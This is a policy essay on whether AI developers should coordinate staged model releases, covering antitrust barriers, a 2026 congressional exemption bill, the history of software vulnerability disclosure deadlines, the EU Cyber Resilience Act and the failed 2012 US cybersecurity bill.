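A company can usually hold back its own product indefinitely, but US antitrust law becomes a problem when competitors agree to do so. Agreements between rivals to limit what they sell are a classic way of raising prices, and courts treat the most blatant kinds as illegal *per se*, regardless of the companies' reasons. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

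A joint delay looks like the first kind, because several sellers would be agreeing to keep a product from most of their customers. Just Security argues that it might count as a *per se* violation, and that public safety arguments tend to do badly even under the rule of reason. Companies might face the same problem if they agreed to give the government 90 days with a new model instead of the 30 in President Trump's executive order. Each company could offer the longer period alone, but it would fall behind its competitors.

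In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how competitors could legally work together. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they gave company lawyers some idea of how the agencies would view a joint project. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A more cautious proposal in Lawfare would have the agencies say they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Neither step would stop a private company or a state from suing.

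A company can also ask the FTC or the Justice Department for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, and the head start may last only four months.

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement shows how far companies have been willing to go without more legal protection. The categories of information the forum lists do not include release dates. Its members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-up. Meserole testified that antitrust worries had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

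It is hard to say how much of this caution is about the law. Just Security calls antitrust fear a "central factor" but accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart. Its evidence is largely statements by the companies and off-the-record remarks by their staff, and it names no case in which anyone sued over AI safety work. The writers also developed an earlier version of the legislation they recommend, through a group called the Law Reform Institute. Still, a lawyer who sees an unclear rule and a large possible penalty will normally advise against meeting, so the fear could keep companies apart even if the agencies would never sue.

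### What the Collaboration Act would allow

On 23 July 2026 two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to remove some of this risk. U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt certain agreements from antitrust law if they addressed one of six kinds of AI risk:

- the theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security
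- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- weak protection against unauthorised access that could lead to any of these, or that benefits one of the four countries

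For these purposes, companies could exchange information and help. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development, release or use, which is the part relevant to a phased rollout. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval.

To be protected, a company facing an antitrust case would have to convince a court that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for one of the permitted purposes. "Exclusively" means that only an insubstantial part of the action could serve other ends. A rollout that also gave some participants a commercial advantage could therefore be harder to defend, since a competitor could argue that the advantage was one of its purposes. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely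 to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had meant well.

The bill's permission to share information does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but the bill does not repeat those exclusions for joint delays. There may be a good reason for this, because a staged release is by design a joint refusal to serve most customers for a time. Catching abuse would then depend mostly on the "exclusive purpose" test. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers whom the companies had agreed not to serve might never learn the terms.

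The bill would allow companies to coordinate but not require them to. A developer that preferred to release immediately could legally ignore the others. The exemption has some momentum in Congress. In June, Representative Bob Latta, one of the bill's July sponsors, offered the U.S. House *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which contained an earlier version of it.

### Would a statute do the job better?

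Everything so far supports a common rule about timing, but it does not show that the rule should be voluntary. Congress could require every American developer of such a model to hold it back for, say, 120 days and serve approved defenders first. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that waits because the law requires it has not made a deal with its rivals. The voluntary route may also need an act of Congress before company lawyers will allow it, so the associations' preference cannot rest on keeping Congress out altogether.

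Speed is the best argument for the voluntary form. Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing within eight weeks of announcing it. When fear of antitrust law discouraged companies from sharing information about cyber threats, Congress did not pass a law to settle the matter until 20 months after the agencies' reassurance in April 2014. If rivals catch up in 4 to 7 months, a law that takes 20 months arrives too late for the model that prompted it. But this argument applies only to the first such model, because a law already in force could apply to the next one on the day it appeared. Governments can also move quickly when they have the power. In June the administration used existing export controls to restrict Anthropic's strongest models for 18 days.

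The companies also have more expertise, though their advantage has shrunk. Developers know their models best, and their partners know which systems would be hardest to repair. But OpenAI asked two government institutes to test its cyber model, and Anthropic relies on the US government to help vet its least restricted users. A regulator could build on this government expertise and would still have to compete for qualified staff with companies that pay much more.

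The voluntary programmes have also been easy to revise. In six months Anthropic changed its partner list and then replaced the single list with three tiers with different blocks. A statute based on the original arrangement would have locked in a design that the company soon abandoned. Congress could avoid this by writing only the waiting period into law, but the right length for that period is uncertain. In the model above, it depends on how fast defenders fix flaws, which nobody has measured well.

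The objection to a voluntary scheme is that it doesn't bind companies outside it. An American company could decline to join, as the Forum's membership shows important ones sometimes do. A foreign developer could also ignore the scheme, but an American statute would have little hold on it either. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released open weights in Beijing, a waiting period set in Washington would not keep them from attackers. A statute's advantage over a voluntary scheme therefore lasts only from the first American defection to the first comparable foreign release. In the earlier example, that period ran from day 30 to day 120, during which the share of flaws fixed rose from 29% to 75%. If every American developer was willing to wait anyway, a statute would have no advantage.

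Whether a voluntary agreement works depends mainly on how willing companies are to wait. Some may want to wait if their rivals do, and the agreement mainly has to reassure them. Others may want to release early especially when their rivals are waiting, because they would have the market to themselves, and reassurance only makes that more tempting. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back, which suggests that the leaders are closer to the first group, although OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Their restraint is weaker evidence about a company that is behind and needs customers. BSA's scheme has no penalties, so it would depend on that company's goodwill too.

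## What does the history of vulnerability disclosure show about voluntary coordination?

For more than 25 years, people in software security have worked under rules that nobody could enforce in court. For most of that time, no law settled whom someone who found a flaw in another company's product should tell, or when. Through debate, researchers, public bodies and software makers (vendors) developed a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, then publishes once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. It is the nearest precedent for BSA's partnership, and in many ways an encouraging one, but vendors' goodwill achieved rather little until outsiders began setting deadlines.

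### From secrecy to full disclosure

Researchers at first reported flaws quietly. From 1988 they could send them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was available. Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2001) that vendors could ignore reports without consequence because CERT/CC would not publish without a fix. Many flaws stayed open for years, he wrote, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak out.

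Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything they knew on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with a working exploit. This forced vendors to hurry. By Schneier's account, it turned an industry that ignored security into one that fixed flaws as fast as it could. He was relying on memory rather than data, and he ran a security company, but the vendors' side largely agreed with him about how much researchers were publishing.

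Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that researchers who posted instructions for exploiting software flaws to mailing lists were also helping criminals. Five worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines, had caused billions of dollars of damage in the past year. Every one used a flaw for which step-by-step instructions had been published, and in some cases the worm's author had copied the published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators need the patch but not the instructions, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. He asked researchers to hold back such details by choice and promised that Microsoft would build an industry-wide consensus.

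Schneier conceded that handing out easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible, and he wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice. But attackers sometimes knew of a flaw long before the vendor did, and vendors tended to dismiss a flaw as theoretical until they saw working code. He also noticed that Culp had asked researchers for restraint without promising that Microsoft would fix what they reported.

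The two men were largely arguing about different stages in handling a flaw. The worms Culp cited struck after vendors had issued patches, in some cases as much as a year later. They are good evidence that publishing attack code can hurt people who are slow to install a patch, but they don't show whether vendors would have written those patches without the threat of publicity. The rules that eventually lasted treated the stages separately, setting a deadline for the fix and a further wait before the technical details came out.

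### Attempts at a common rule

A year before Culp's essay, CERT/CC (2000) changed its policy, announcing on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could move the date if attackers were already using the flaw, if the threat was unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix required changing an established standard. It would not distribute exploits, according to Route Fifty's *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000). Vendors can negotiate, but CERT/CC makes the final decision on what appears on its website (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*).

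The Defense Department funded CERT/CC, so the arrangement was not purely private, but no vendor had a legal duty to meet the 45-day deadline. Schneier reported that CERT/CC gave paying subscribers the vulnerability details at once while everyone else waited, an early form of priority access. He thought that a special group of insiders would create its own problems.

In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake made the most careful attempt at a rule for everyone. They submitted *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft grew out of a conference that Microsoft had held the previous November, a few weeks after Culp's essay, but it made substantial demands of vendors. Under its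 terms, they had to make reporting as easy as possible, including for people who were not their customers. They also had to answer a report within seven days, stay in touch at least weekly and fix the flaw within 30 days if they could, with extensions where reasonable. In a Bugtraq post that August, Christey (2002) stressed that researchers could publish if a vendor was not responsive enough.

Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft from the IETF in March 2002. Fisher (2002) reported in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* that the people overseeing the IETF's security work felt it should write technical standards, not rules for human conduct. Critics also worried that the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. That December, Christey (2002) wrote that even the 30-day period had been controversial, because some researchers wanted less time and some vendors wanted more. He regretted losing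 the IETF mainly because anybody could comment there and it had international reach, and he knew of no equivalent body for human practices. BSA's partnership would face the same difficulty, since no existing institution obviously has both the standing to run it and a process open to people outside the industry.

Vendors then formed their own forum, the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS), a Microsoft-led group of 11 security companies and software developers that released voluntary guidelines in July 2003 (IT World Canada). The guidelines drew on the Christey and Wysopal text. They typically gave the vendor 30 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch before anyone released technical details (OODA Loop). An earlier draft recommended binding arbitration when a vendor and a researcher could not agree (Datamation).

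These terms were sensible, and Google later adopted very similar ones. But critics objected that only vendors supported them, and Christey had already complained that OIS offered no open discussion. Fisher (2003), in *Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process*, found that researchers attacked the plan, though many others welcomed it. Researchers outside the group had little reason to follow its rules, and OIS had no way to hurry a slow vendor. It revised the guidelines in 2004 and then faded away.

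### Ninety days

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait, and Microsoft complained publicly. A month later Google kept the 90-day deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way.

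Google has adjusted the policy several times since. Under the version it introduced in 2021, if a vendor delivers a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to produce the patch. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. The aim is to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they often pass on a fix long after the original vendor has released it.

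By Google's count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days in 2018. Google is assessing its own programme here, and it deals mostly with large, well-staffed companies. Vendors had also become better at security for other reasons, such as customers' demands and the spread of programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. Even so, this is a clear change from the years when flaws could go unfixed indefinitely.

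Google has no legal authority over Microsoft or Apple, and neither company agreed to the deadline. Project Zero can impose it because it has found the flaw and everyone believes it will publish. The scheme is therefore voluntary for Google but close to compulsory for the vendor. Organizations also didn't have to agree on one deadline. CERT/CC kept its 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allows 120, so the exact length seems to have mattered less than the certainty of publication.

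The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered the vendor's side of disclosure in two standards. ISO/IEC 29147 describes how to receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 describes how to investigate and repair a flaw. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a fixed number of days. A company that wants to handle vulnerabilities well can follow them, much as Christey and Wysopal had hoped, but they put no pressure on a company that doesn't.

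### Why a deadline speeds up a vendor

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) explains why the pressure matters. In its model, a public body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing this, chooses when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more because it has to pull engineers off other work, but patching more slowly costs its customers more because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. The vendor bears only part of the customers' losses, through lost sales and a damaged reputation, so it waits longer than would be best overall.

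A simplified version with invented numbers makes the mechanism visible. Suppose that producing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor $2,025,000/*t*, so that a 90-day patch costs $22,500 and a 45-day patch twice as much. Customers lose $1,000 for each day that the flaw stays open and secret. The vendor bears a quarter of this, so its total bill is

2,025,000/*t* + 250*t*.

On day *t*, waiting one more day saves the vendor about 2,025,000/*t*² dollars. The vendor stops waiting on day 90, when that saving falls to $250, its share of the daily losses. If it bore the full $1,000, it would stop on day 45. When costs follow this pattern, a vendor that bears a share *s* of the losses takes 1/√*s* times as long as it should.

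Now suppose somebody will publish the flaw on a fixed day. Customers' losses jump after that day because every attacker can read about the flaw. The table includes the vendor's development cost and all of the customers' losses.

| Publication deadline | Customers' losses after publication | Vendor patches on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Day 90 | $112,500 |
| Day 45 | $5,000 a day | Day 45 | $90,000 |
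| Day 45 | $2,000 a day | Day 64 | About $114,000 |
| Day 64 | $2,000 a day | Day 64 | About $96,000 |

If losses after publication are $5,000 a day, the vendor's share is $1,250 a day. That is more than it saves by waiting past day 45, so it delivers the patch on the deadline. If losses are $2,000 a day, its share is only $500, so it misses the deadline. Customers are then exposed for 19 days, and the total cost is slightly higher than with no deadline. A later deadline that the vendor will meet works better. A deadline therefore helps when missing it would cost the vendor enough to make it deliver on time, and otherwise does harm.

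The full model led Arora and colleagues to the same general advice, to shorten the period of secrecy to push the vendor to patch faster. In some cases the best policy is to release the patch and publish the vulnerability at the same time. They also tested the vendors' usual objection that rushed patches are worse, and found that a longer period of secrecy does not always produce a better patch.

Real vendors behave roughly as the model predicts. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to measure how long vendors took to patch. The paper estimated that after a flaw was published, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching each day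 while the flaw was secret, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. If publication raised that chance to 2.5%, half would still be open after about 27 days.

Vendors patched severe flaws sooner than less severe ones, and open-source projects were faster than companies that keep their code private. Vendors were slower with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that an outside coordinator helped beyond the effect of publication itself. Published flaws were not a random sample, though, so some of that effect may come from the kind of flaw that tends to become public. Publication also helps attackers until users install the patch, so patching speed is not all that matters.

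### Who could set the date in a phased rollout?

A researcher who finds a software flaw can put pressure on the vendor by threatening to publish it after a deadline, such as 90 days. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable leverage. The company owns the model, so a hospital or security firm that the partnership turns away cannot threaten to release it.

Restricted access may even weaken the existing pressure on software makers to fix flaws. When a partner in Project Glasswing scans its own code, it is both the finder and the vendor. No outsider knows about the flaw, so no disclosure deadline applies, and the partner can repair it whenever that suits its budget. Independent researchers, who might have found the same flaw and set a deadline, do not yet have the model. This is uncomfortably close to the situation before 2000, although flaws are now found sooner and the partners have fixed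 many of them.

AI developers could supply some of the missing pressure to fix flaws. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it is in the same position as Google's Project Zero and can set its own deadline for publishing the flaw. It could also require partners to report how quickly they fix the flaws they find as a condition of keeping access. Many partners have not yet given a figure.

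The other source of pressure is the end of the head start. A software maker that expects every attacker to have an equally capable model on a known date has a strong reason to finish patching before then. BSA's partnership would set no such date. A fixed maximum length for the head start would work more like a disclosure deadline, with the same risk that many defenders might be unprepared when the day arrives. CERT/CC and Google both decided that the risk was worth taking for a single flaw, but releasing a model that can find thousands of flaws on a fixed schedule is a much bigger step.

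A government could hold the developers themselves to a date. CERT/CC shows that a publicly funded body can do this without a statute, but only because researchers chose to send it their findings and it could publish them. A government body in BSA's partnership would have no such power unless developers or a law gave it.

### When disclosure became binding

By 2020 coordinated disclosure was routine among large technology companies, but most US federal agencies had felt little pressure to adopt it and still had no formal way for an outsider to report a flaw in their systems. In September of that year the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which gave civilian agencies 90 days to publish a disclosure policy and two years to extend it to all their internet-accessible systems. Agencies must promise not to pursue legal action against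 people who look for flaws in good faith, and they may ask a researcher to keep quiet only for a reasonable, limited time.

The directive closely copied voluntary practice and made it compulsory for organisations that had lagged behind. It left researchers free to publish. This is a fair point for the associations, because the lawyers who wrote the directive could draw on 20 years of voluntary trial and error.

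The European Union went much further with its Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products or that a severe incident has affected a product's security.

| | First warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
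|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that attackers are exploiting | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available |
| Severe security incident | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The duty covers products already on the market and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, including many of BSA's members.

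While the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts warned against the 24-hour rule in an October 2023 open letter. They objected that dozens of government agencies would get a running list of unpatched flaws. Spies could use the list, hackers could steal it, and researchers might stop reporting flaws if they expected governments to hear about them within a day. The experts instead wanted manufacturers to report within 72 hours of a patch becoming public, and a ban on using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

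The experts' fear had some basis. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the reports also reached bodies with ties to Chinese intelligence. EU lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but addressed part of the criticism by limiting the duty to flaws that a malicious actor has exploited, which are no longer fully secret. A researcher's private discovery does not trigger the duty, and a national team can delay passing on a report if it has good security grounds. ENISA's store of reports will still be an attractive target, and the duty is too new for anyone to know how well the agency can protect it.

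On 27 August 2026, two weeks before the reporting duty began, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on cyber defence. The signatories asked businesses to fix the weaknesses in their own software, governments to coordinate with each other and with industry, and leading AI companies to give access, money and training to those who defend critical infrastructure. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority* that Europe was about to make much of this compulsory.

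That is true of reporting but not yet of repairs. The Act's duties to fix flaws without delay and to run a disclosure policy take effect only in December 2027, and even then it sets no number of days for a patch. Nor does it require AI companies to give anyone access to their models. Model access is the issue closest to BSA's partnership, so the signatories were asking for something that European law leaves to them. Slow governments can also delay binding rules, much as slow companies can delay voluntary ones. Constantin notes that three member states are about two years late in adopting the EU directive meant to coordinate governments and industry.

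The Act weakens the American associations' complaint that reporting rules overstretch security teams. Their members that sell software in Europe must now be able to report an exploited flaw within a day. A similar American duty would add less work for those companies than it would have a year ago, provided it used the same definitions and forms, a condition the associations would rightly insist on.

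### How AI strains the 90-day deadline

The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw made sense when a skilled person might find a handful of serious flaws in a product in a year. In their joint letter of May 2026, the associations estimated that AI tools now do a year's worth of manual security testing in a few weeks. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by late May, at least 967 still had no known patch in early November, well past 90 days, though some of those reports were no doubt mistaken. Strictly applying the deadline would have meant publishing them all, giving attackers a list of unpatched flaws.

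A deadline works by pushing a vendor that could move faster to do so. Hurrying is much harder for a volunteer with hundreds of reports to check. In the simplified model, suppose that hurrying costs nine times as much for this maintainer and that customers lose $5,000 a day after publication. Without a deadline, the patch arrives on day 270 and the total cost is $337,500. A 90-day deadline brings the patch forward to about day 121, but it exposes users for a month and raises the total cost to about $395,000. A 135-day deadline, which the maintainer would meet, lowers the total cost to $270,000. For overloaded projects, the model therefore favours a longer deadline over none.

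Attackers' use of AI, however, is a reason to shorten disclosure deadlines. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if nobody else finds it, and several companies now have models that can search the same code. The extra 30 days that Project Zero allows after a patch also lose much of their value if attackers need only hours to build an exploit, or minutes, according to the American Fintech Council's letter.

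No single disclosure deadline can satisfy both pressures. A finder could set the date by the severity of the flaw and the number of people available to fix it, and send a tested patch with each report to shorten the repair time rather than the period of secrecy. The associations want the government to modernise coordinated disclosure and invest in the CVE system, the numbered public catalogue of known flaws, so that it can handle the volume. They do not say what a modern deadline would look like or who should enforce it. Project Zero could set its own deadline because it had a small team, a short list of flaws and vendors with the staff to respond. An AI developer with thousands of findings could publish more flaws than Google ever could, but has far less reason to be confident that publishing them would lead to patches.

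## What happened when Congress tried to legislate cybersecurity?

Researchers and software makers worked out how to disclose flaws with little help from legislators, but Congress tried to regulate the systems that those flaws expose, such as power grids, water plants and pipelines. According to *US Senate fails to approve cybersecurity measure* (Lardner, 2012), private companies own more than 80% of this critical infrastructure, so any standards would have applied mostly to businesses. The main bill failed in 2012, even after its sponsors made its standards voluntary. For most of the next ten years, the government relied on arrangements close to those the business lobby had asked for, so the period is a rough trial of the approach BSA now recommends for AI.

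### The bill and its softer successor

Senators Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the sponsors of the first version, S. 2105, in February 2012. The bill would have had the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identify the most critical systems and set security requirements that their owners had to meet. Government and industry would have drafted the requirements together as general principles, leaving companies to choose how to meet them. In a later debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), Lieberman said the bill covered only systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or serious harm to national security.

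The sponsors lacked the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, so in July they introduced a revised bill, S. 3414. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Senate To Consider Compromise Cybersecurity Legislation*, a council of federal agencies chaired by DHS would identify the types of infrastructure most in need of protection, and Congress would have 60 days to reject its choices. Groups of companies and security experts in each sector would then recommend practices for the council to adopt.

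Companies could ignore these practices, but those that followed them and obtained a certificate would get faster security clearances, priority technical help and better information about threats. In some lawsuits over cyber incidents, they would also be protected from punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2012), the White House's Office of Management and Budget called the new measures "less robust" than earlier drafts but still wanted the Senate to pass them.

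Two provisions gave companies some reason for suspicion. An agency that already regulated a sector could make the recommended practices compulsory there if its existing powers allowed it. The council would also study whether the government should favour certified companies in its purchasing, and such a preference might have made certification hard to refuse for firms that depended on federal contracts.

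### Why the Chamber still said no

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed both versions. Tom Ridge, who had been the first secretary of DHS, testified for the Chamber against the first version, which DHS would have enforced. In *Securing America’s Future*, Ridge (2012) predicted that officials would turn flexible standards into detailed instructions, and that companies would then work on passing inspections instead of stopping attackers. He argued that uniform rules might help attackers, because a hacker who learned to beat one company's defences could beat those of every similar company. He also argued that outside audits would burden small firms and give more people access to sensitive details.

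Ridge also opposed a duty to report significant incidents. He argued that a broad duty would overwhelm the government with data, and that the proposals did not require the government to share anything in return. He wanted Congress to protect companies that voluntarily shared information about threats.

DHS's record partly supported these worries. Senator Chuck Grassley told the Senate that the department had spent nearly $500 million on a security programme for chemical plants and, five years later, had only just begun to approve security plans for more than 4,000 sites. The argument about uniform defences is weaker, at least for basic precautions. Requiring everybody to replace factory-set passwords removes an easy way in without giving attackers any useful information.

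S. 3414 met many of Ridge's objections on paper, but on 31 July the Chamber told every senator in a letter that it "strongly opposes" the bill. It argued that the sponsors were passing off government mandates as "voluntary" standards and warned that it might count the vote in its annual scorecard on members of Congress. The Chamber said on its blog that a government-run voluntary system would be "only a short hop" from a mandatory one, because the administration had both the intent and the regulatory leverage to make it mandatory. Some groups object to voluntary government testing of AI models today for much the same reason.

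The sponsors replied that they were "baffled". Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, pointed to a 2011 white paper in which the Chamber and other groups had recommended incentives for companies that voluntarily improved their security. This was awkward for the Chamber, but its positions did not quite contradict each other. The white paper asked for a "menu of market incentives", while S. 3414 tied its incentives to practices that a federal council would approve, so a company could reasonably want what the white paper proposed and still fear the bill.

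Under the bill, agencies could make practices compulsory only by using powers they already had. Lieberman pointed out in November that the president could order regulators to do much the same without a bill. But an approved list of practices would have saved regulators most of the work and made it harder for companies to call the resulting rules unreasonable.

Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large companies, seemed unsure what the bill did. In the *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414* (2012), Ajay Banga, then head of MasterCard, wrote that the bill gave agencies "broad new regulatory authorities". In announcing the letter, the group said that the bill created no new regulatory authorities but might allow standards to become mandatory (Business Roundtable, 2012). The announcement is closer to the text of the bill as WilmerHale describes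 it.

### Why the bill failed

On 26 July the Senate voted 84 to 11 to take up the bill. On 2 August, two days after the Chamber's letter, a motion to end debate got 52 votes to 46, eight short of the 60 it needed. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, blamed the Chamber. He said in the Congressional Record (2012) that it was telling Republicans to vote no, "believing they will get something better later on". A second attempt in November also fell short, with 51 votes to 47.

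The votes were on different questions, so the letter may not have changed minds, even though the timing suggests it did. A senator could support debating the bill and still oppose ending the debate, and Republicans complained that Reid had not allowed enough amendments. Baker (2012), in *What Happened to the Cybersecurity Bill?*, agreed that the Chamber "wanted this bill dead" and had accepted the sponsors' concessions without offering any in return. But Baker, a lawyer and former DHS official, also blamed privacy groups, the White House and Senator John McCain. The White House had threatened to veto a narrower House bill on information sharing, and McCain, who led the opposition, could not deliver a compromise.

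The two sides also disagreed about whether the Chamber had tried to improve the bill. Senator Dianne Feinstein said she had asked it for better wording on protection from lawsuits and had received none. After the August vote, a Chamber official said the Chamber had gone back to the Senate with recommendations for finding common ground, according to the Global Energy Institute's *Chamber Defends Its Stance on Cyber Legislation* (2012). The same article reports the Chamber's view that even voluntary guidelines would "impose new obligations on participating companies". Almost any worthwhile voluntary scheme would do so, including the one BSA proposes for AI.

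Technology companies were much friendlier to the bill. Cisco, Oracle and two technology trade associations praised the first version, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *IT Industry, National & Homeland Defense Leaders Lend Support to Cybersecurity Act*. In July the Senate Homeland Security Committee announced that Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and others supported the revised version.

In March, BSA (2012) also praised S. 2105, the version with compulsory standards, as a "robust bill" that covered the most important areas. It praised several other bills too, so this was not a full endorsement. Still, BSA was willing to praise a bill that imposed compulsory security standards on the owners of power plants and banks, who might have bought more from its members to meet them. In their May 2026 letter, the associations similarly asked for new security duties for public bodies but none for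 AI developers.

### What the largest companies said

Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the bill's sponsors, doubted that the Chamber spoke for its members. On 19 September 2012 he wrote to the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies, asking eight questions about their security practices and any concerns they had about the bill. His staff reported the answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of the Feedback on Cybersecurity from “Fortune 500” Companies* (2013).

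About 300 companies replied, including more than 80 of the largest 100. Very few opposed the bill outright, and only some of those said they agreed with the Chamber. Many supported a federal programme as long as it stayed voluntary. They worried about rigid, "one-size-fits-all" practices, duplication of existing programmes and the confidentiality of what they told the government. Banks and electricity companies feared a new scheme would disturb their relationships with their existing regulators. Nearly every company that replied in detail wanted more sharing of information about threats.

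The survey has serious weaknesses. The staff of the bill's sponsor wrote the summary and used words such as "many" and "very few" instead of counts. Companies chose whether to reply, and those writing to the chairman of a powerful committee had good reason to be polite. One question asked about a programme for developing practices that companies could "adopt as they so choose", a milder description than the Chamber would have given. The survey also left out small firms, although 96% of the Chamber's members had 100 or fewer employees.

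Even so, the Chamber's opposition was clearly stronger than that of many of the biggest businesses. A company that mainly worried that the programme might become compulsory could have asked for an amendment to prevent that. The Chamber's members may have found it easier to agree on opposing the bill outright than on the wording of an amendment. But the survey does support the Chamber on one point, since even companies that liked the programme commonly feared a hidden mandate.

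### The NIST framework

In November Lieberman had predicted that President Obama would act alone if the Senate did not. On 12 February 2013 Obama signed an executive order that directed NIST to write a cybersecurity framework with industry and directed regulators to check whether their existing rules were good enough. NIST held public workshops and published the first version exactly a year later.

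The framework organises security work under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A 2024 revision added a sixth, govern. The original version divided the five functions into 98 outcomes, such as managing users' passwords and other credentials, and linked each to existing technical standards. A company describes which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. NIST sets no pass mark and does not certify companies. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has used it to rebuild its defences or has only completed the paperwork.

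The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had fought S. 3414, went on to promote the framework to its members. In its *Letter supporting S. 1353* (2013), it also backed a bill that gave NIST a continuing role in developing voluntary standards. Congress passed an amended version in December 2014. The law bars federal and state agencies from using information that companies give NIST for this work to regulate those companies. Such a safeguard might have eased the Chamber's fears in 2012, and Congress could write a similar one for an AI partnership. It would protect companies against one way a voluntary scheme can lead to binding rules, though a later Congress could still change the law.

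The administration did not move from voluntary standards to mandatory ones, as the Chamber had predicted it would. In May 2014 the White House announced that regulators had reviewed existing rules and found them sufficient when combined with voluntary partnerships. These regulators included the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water. President Trump made the framework compulsory in 2017, but only for federal agencies.

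Nobody knows how widely private companies use the framework. The research firm Gartner estimated in 2015 that 30% of American organisations used it. In 2022, eight years after the framework appeared, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. For nine sectors, the agencies had not started. The government also did not know whether the framework had made companies safer.

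### The 2015 information-sharing law

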